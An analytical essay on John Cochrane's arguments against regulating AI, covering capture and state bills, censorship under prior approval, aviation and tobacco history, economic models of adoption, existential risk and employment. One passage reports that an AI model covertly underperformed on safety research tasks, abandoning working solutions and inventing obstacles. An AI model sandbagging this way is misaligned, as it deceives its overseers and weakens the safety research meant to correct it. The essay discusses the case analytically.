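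Most of the largest AI companies opposed these bills, which suggests they did not expect to benefit from them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and Meta also lobbied against SB 53, while Anthropic was the one major AI lab to endorse it, according to *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*. In New York, trade associations whose members include Google and Meta opposed the RAISE Act. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president helped fund a political group that campaigned against the bill's sponsor.

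This record counts against the simplest version of Cochrane's claim, that big companies use safety fears to obtain rules. They can also use their influence to avoid rules, so government inaction may be what an industry lobbied for. But a company can sincerely oppose one bill and still want another. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 doesn't show that it had given up on a federal licensing agency, which might suit it better than different duties in every state.

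Anthropic's support for SB 53 could also reflect either self-interest or a sincere belief in its own warnings about AI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to win laws that would overload startups with paperwork. The law's thresholds make that unlikely for most startups, but Anthropic could still benefit if the law made its rivals adopt practices it already followed.

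Thresholds have weaknesses. Legislators can lower them later, and a limit based on computing power becomes outdated as developers learn to train capable models with less. Exempting a startup also does not ensure that large companies will keep publishing the free models it builds on. Opponents of SB 1047 warned that a company such as Meta might stop publishing its models if it could be liable for what other people did with them.

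Capture could still be an argument for better rules rather than none. Such rules could include narrow duties, published decisions and outside auditors whom the companies cannot choose. But the same lobbies influence how rules are designed, as the smaller fines in New York suggest. Stigler thought it useless to preach to regulators without changing their political incentives. One commenter under the forum post *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* accepts that regulation would go badly and prefers an international pause in AI development, which would require less technical competence from governments.

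### Prior approval and censorship

Cochrane worries that prior approval would lead to censorship as well as reduce competition. The podcast host said that at least two signatories of the 2026 statement favour prior approval, and compared it to the way the US government approves drugs. Cochrane replied that chatbots are a means of communication and so "catnip for censorship". He expects a regulator judging a model's safety to first ask it who won the 2020 election, or what happened in Tiananmen Square.

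This is already close to true in China, where officials test chatbots on political questions before the public can use them. American courts are a much stronger obstacle, because they are especially hostile to rules that require permission before speech. chandsooran mentions a satirist who used AI to make a video about a presidential candidate. California treated such videos as election misinformation, and lost in court. That case illustrates Cochrane's fear better than the example he chose, because it involved a law about AI-made speech, but the court also stopped the censorship.

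In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the case Cochrane chose, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs, two states and five social media users, lacked standing. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that they had not shown a sufficient link between officials' pressure and the removal of their posts, or a substantial risk of more such removals. The three dissenting justices thought that one plaintiff had standing and that officials had probably violated her right to free speech. Cochrane's description of the case as government censorship is therefore close to the dissenters' view.

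The officials in *Murthy* could not approve or forbid a platform. They relied on emails, meetings and public criticism, so refusing to create an AI regulator would not prevent this kind of pressure. But Cochrane can fairly answer that an official who could withhold a licence would have far more leverage, and might never need to make a threat that a court could examine.

He also complains that chatbots already give "the party line" on vaccines. American companies released those chatbots without needing prior approval, which suggests that much of the caution he dislikes comes from the companies themselves.

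Rules about dangerous capabilities avoid most of the censorship objection. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. Developers write and publish their own safety plans, and no official decides which answers about elections or vaccines are acceptable. Cochrane wants governments to regulate research that makes viruses more dangerous, so he would have trouble objecting to the same concern about software.

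The separation is less secure under prior approval, even if the law mentions only weapons. To test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, an examiner has to question it about biology and decide which answers are too dangerous to release. Some of those answers will also be useful to doctors or to critics of the government's response to an epidemic. A legislature could limit the examiner to a published list of tests and let developers appeal to a court, but models become outdated within months, so a model may be obsolete before the court rules.

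## Whether harms can be corrected after they appear

If courts and agencies are too slow to examine a model before it becomes obsolete, they may also be too slow to deal with the damage it does. Cochrane's case for waiting assumes they will be quick enough. He says there has always been time to learn about a technology, correct its faults and regulate it where necessary.

### The regulator of 1910

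Cochrane uses the airplane as his example. In a passage that chandsooran quotes, he asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. On the Cato Institute podcast, he said that Orville Wright hadn't needed a regulator to tell him how to set his flaps.

No regulator could have written that book in 1910, because much of it records what engineers learned from later crashes. But American lawmakers acted earlier than the example suggests. Connecticut began licensing pilots and registering aircraft in 1911, three years before the first scheduled airline flight. The law probably did little for safety, but it didn't prevent air travel from developing.

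Federal rules followed in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and writing traffic rules. By then more than 30 airmail pilots had died in crashes. Aviation companies lobbied for the law because they doubted the public would buy tickets until flying was safer. Stigler's theory predicts that an industry will ask for its own regulator, but here passengers wanted much the same thing. The rules on fares and routes that shielded established airlines came in 1938.

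The act's timing supports Cochrane, since Congress legislated after two decades of experience. But Congress learned from that experience to require approval in advance. Boeing, for example, had to get the 737 certified before any airline could carry passengers in it.

The 737 also shows that a correction can come late even under close scrutiny. A 737 MAX, a new version of the plane, crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people. Investigators soon suspected its flight-control software, and regulators warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators grounded the fleet only after a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. Cochrane could fairly reply that the same regulators had approved the plane after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees.

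Other corrections took decades. Axios (2026) quotes Cochrane as glad that no "policy maker" had steered the development of the steam engine. None did, and from 1816 onwards boiler explosions on American steamboats killed large numbers of passengers. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and did not pass an effective one, with pressure tests and licensed engineers, until 1852. Regulating cigarettes took even longer. According to Female Invest's *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, British scientists showed in the 1950s that smoking causes cancer, and companies fight whatever regulation anyone attempts. The US Food and Drug Administration did not gain broad power over tobacco until 2009.

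### What waiting costs

A simple condition, meant only as an illustration, helps to separate the points in dispute. Acting early pays when

e × p × h × T > C

Here e is the chance that the rule works, p the chance that the harm occurs, h the damage per year, T the number of years before people would correct the harm without the rule, and C the total cost of the rule, including lost benefits.

Suppose a harm has a 10% chance of occurring and would cost $300 million a year, and a rule costing $200 million is certain to prevent it. The rule would save an average of $30 million a year, so waiting is better if the harm would be corrected within about 6.7 years. If the rule has only a 50% chance of working, that limit doubles to about 13.3 years.

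Cochrane thinks e is small, because regulators know little and often serve the industry, and that C is large and T short. If a captured regulator would make matters worse, e is effectively negative, and no delay is long enough to justify the rule. People who worry about AI mostly argue that p and h are larger than he thinks, or that T is longer. A short T doesn't settle the question by itself, because serious harm can occur before the correction. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX less than five months after the first crash, but a second crash had already killed 157 people.

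The condition doesn't account for what people learn while they wait. Two economic models include this learning, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, but no one knows in advance whether it will. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

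A sector should switch once its gain this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is the chance that a disaster is coming, times the rate at which it would arrive, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the size of the loss if it is stuck. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more sectors should switch over time, starting with those with the least to lose.

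In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster exists, an average wait of 20 years for it to arrive, an even chance that a sector cannot then switch back to the old technology, and damage of one to five times the sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the potential damage grows with capability, while a short delay gives up only a little of a very valuable future. This holds only in sectors where damage would exceed what the technology produces. Where damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

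These long delays depend heavily on the example's assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old. With the same figures, even the safest sector would at first need it to be 25% better before switching, and in the slower case no sector would switch for about 18 years. A technology that was already much more productive would meet the 25% threshold immediately.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The government could tax each sector's use of it, or restrict it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen. Either policy requires officials to know roughly how much damage each sector might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman call this requirement reasonable and cite the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter rules on "high risk" uses. The Act shows that legislators are willing to guess which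 uses are dangerous, but Cochrane would question their accuracy.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes how Acemoglu and Lensman model learning. In their model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that harm shows up only through use, so wider use makes people more likely to notice it.

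His model has two periods. Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI turns out to be harmful, damage of 4. Without any learning, a planner should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. At 30%, adopting loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but the planner then knows whether AI is harmful and can withdraw it if so. The 70% chance of keeping a benefit of 1 in the second period is worth 0.63 if the planner values later gains at nine-tenths of present ones. This exceeds the expected loss of 0.2, so the planner should adopt AI in the first period.

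The answer changes if nobody can withdraw the technology. A planner who expects AI to do more good than harm should then be more cautious than if there were nothing to learn, while one who expects more harm than good may still want to try a little of it.

The two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption may help people learn, and suggest trying the technology in a few sectors. How much testing can reveal depends on the kind of harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but they can't learn much there about how AI will affect employment. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real use.

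Gans's model supports Cochrane's case better than the history of aviation does, although neither paper responds to Cochrane. But the planner in Gans's model gets a perfect signal of harm after full adoption and has the power to act on it. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so a slow or hidden harm could be very widespread before anyone recognised it. He also recommends preparing for harms by spending on social security and cybersecurity and supporting alternative AI designs, since it may be too late to change the dominant design by the time a harm appears. Cochrane would object to both models because the planner in each wants only what is best for society.

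### Harms that leave no second attempt

People who worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, reply to Cochrane that if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to write the better rule. The history of technology can't reassure them much either, because nobody would have survived such a failure to record it.

In the condition above, T has no limit. But that alone would justify any rule with the slightest chance of working, however burdensome, against any imaginable catastrophe. The argument therefore has to rest on how likely the catastrophe is and whether a rule would make it less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%. Although that figure is opinion rather than measurement, it is far too high to ignore. Gans mostly sets the subject aside, arguing that people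 fear a future general intelligence and not the prediction software he had in mind in 2024. That distinction is harder to maintain now that companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

The forum commenter who preferred an international pause to regulation was replying directly to Cochrane's essay, and thought Cochrane did not take existential risk seriously enough. The commenter excused this because Cochrane is an economist who had probably only recently begun to think about AI. A pause would need less technical skill from governments than regulation would, because inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was training a very large model, which is easier than judging whether a finished model is safe.

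But an international pause would require governments to trust or check each other, and any pause would delay the benefits of the next models. Cochrane says on the podcast that the United States can slow AI at home but not in China, and he welcomes the rivalry because it discourages governments from stopping the technology. His argument counts more against a pause by one country than against a pause by treaty. Appeals for a voluntary pause have achieved little so far. In 2023 more than a thousand researchers and executives called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, and an article in Business & Finance reported no sign that anyone had paused.

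Cochrane's best reply is that smaller failures will probably come before a catastrophe and give people time to react, though this depends on somebody noticing the failures.

A recent case gives Cochrane some support. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as AI capabilities research and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. The company found and published the problem itself, and no regulator had to approve the model first.

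But such a fault would be easy to miss, since poor work on a hard problem looks much like an honest failure. Staff who noticed it might not find the cause, and then they would not know how to prevent the next one. The fault would also weaken safety research, which people would rely on to correct other faults. Outsiders would hear of it only if the company chose to tell them. A duty to report such findings would make waiting safer and seems unlikely to stifle anyone.

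### Jobs

Cochrane and his opponents have argued most directly about harm to employment. On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, released a three-paragraph statement. Brynjolfsson, who had also led the book in which "Just Relax" appeared, was one of its four organisers. The signatories warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, with large-scale job losses among the risks. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand these changes and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI.

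Cochrane replied on X, "You must be kidding," and objected that policymakers were being asked to act before they had any idea what they were doing. Korinek, another of the organisers, who was on leave at Anthropic, had already given a partial answer in the announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). He said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them a few years.

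Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher who has written with Brynjolfsson and founded a company with him, refused to sign the letter. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* he agrees that AI will transform the economy but rejects what he calls upstream governance, or building guardrails before the effects are known. In his edited version of the letter, he asks leaders to build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". This improves on Cochrane's advice to wait and see, because McAfee accepts that a fast response needs preparation. One reader replied that Congress had still done nothing about social media and children after more than a decade.

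Cochrane told the podcast that new machines have always left people with other work to do, and that the American labour market was extremely healthy. Some of the figures he gave from memory were wrong. He said unemployment, at 4.1%, was the lowest since the 1960s. That rate is low, but it was lower in 2000, 2019 and 2023. He also said that about 2.5 million people lose a job each month and slightly more find one. About 5 million people leave a job in a typical month, most of them by choice, and about as many start one. He put the share of American workers in farming in 1900 at 70%, but it was roughly 40%. The 70% figure fits the early nineteenth century, so the move off the land took much longer than he implied, and workers had more time to adjust.

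Newer evidence is mixed. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a revised version of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which Brynjolfsson co-wrote. It found no widespread displacement, but among workers aged 22 to 25, the employment gap between occupations in which AI can do much of the work and those in which it can do less had widened to 19%.

When the podcast host raised the earlier version, Cochrane suggested that many graduates had chosen degrees that prepared them badly for any workplace. His explanation can't easily account for why young people in exposed occupations, such as software development, did worse than others of the same age. The end of technology companies' hiring boom after the pandemic is a better rival explanation.

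McAfee points to contrary evidence, such as fairly low unemployment among younger workers, more advertisements for software jobs and faster hiring at companies that adopt AI. Cochrane is right so far that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but we can no longer safely say that the statistics show no effect.

The same forum commenter raised the harder problem that AI could push wages below what a person needs to live on. Cochrane's history of new jobs doesn't resolve this, and he says that wages matter more than jobs in the long run. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for 50 cents, employers will not pay a person much more than that for it, however many jobs there are. Cochrane recalls that the men who drove horse wagons found other work when engines arrived. The horses didn't find other work, and their numbers collapsed. Whether people fare more like the drivers or the horses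 depends on whether valuable work remains that AI does badly or expensively.

Governor Newsom had already issued an executive order in May 2026. *The AI Jobs Panic Comes to Sacramento*, a critical account from the International Center for Law & Economics, lists its contents: research reviews, an employment dashboard, studies of new safety-net programmes and of collective bargaining, and revisions to the state law that requires employers to give notice of mass layoffs. Cochrane was struck by the order's inclusion of worker-owned companies and subsidised employment, which he called answers from the 1930s. He warned that companies will hire fewer people if firing them becomes difficult. That is a serious objection to new job protections, but not to a dashboard, which costs little and which a government needs if it is going to wait for harms to appear before acting.

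The layoff law may illustrate his point about early rules better than his own examples do. Nobody yet knows whether employers will respond to AI mainly by dismissing people or by hiring fewer, and an employer that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to report.
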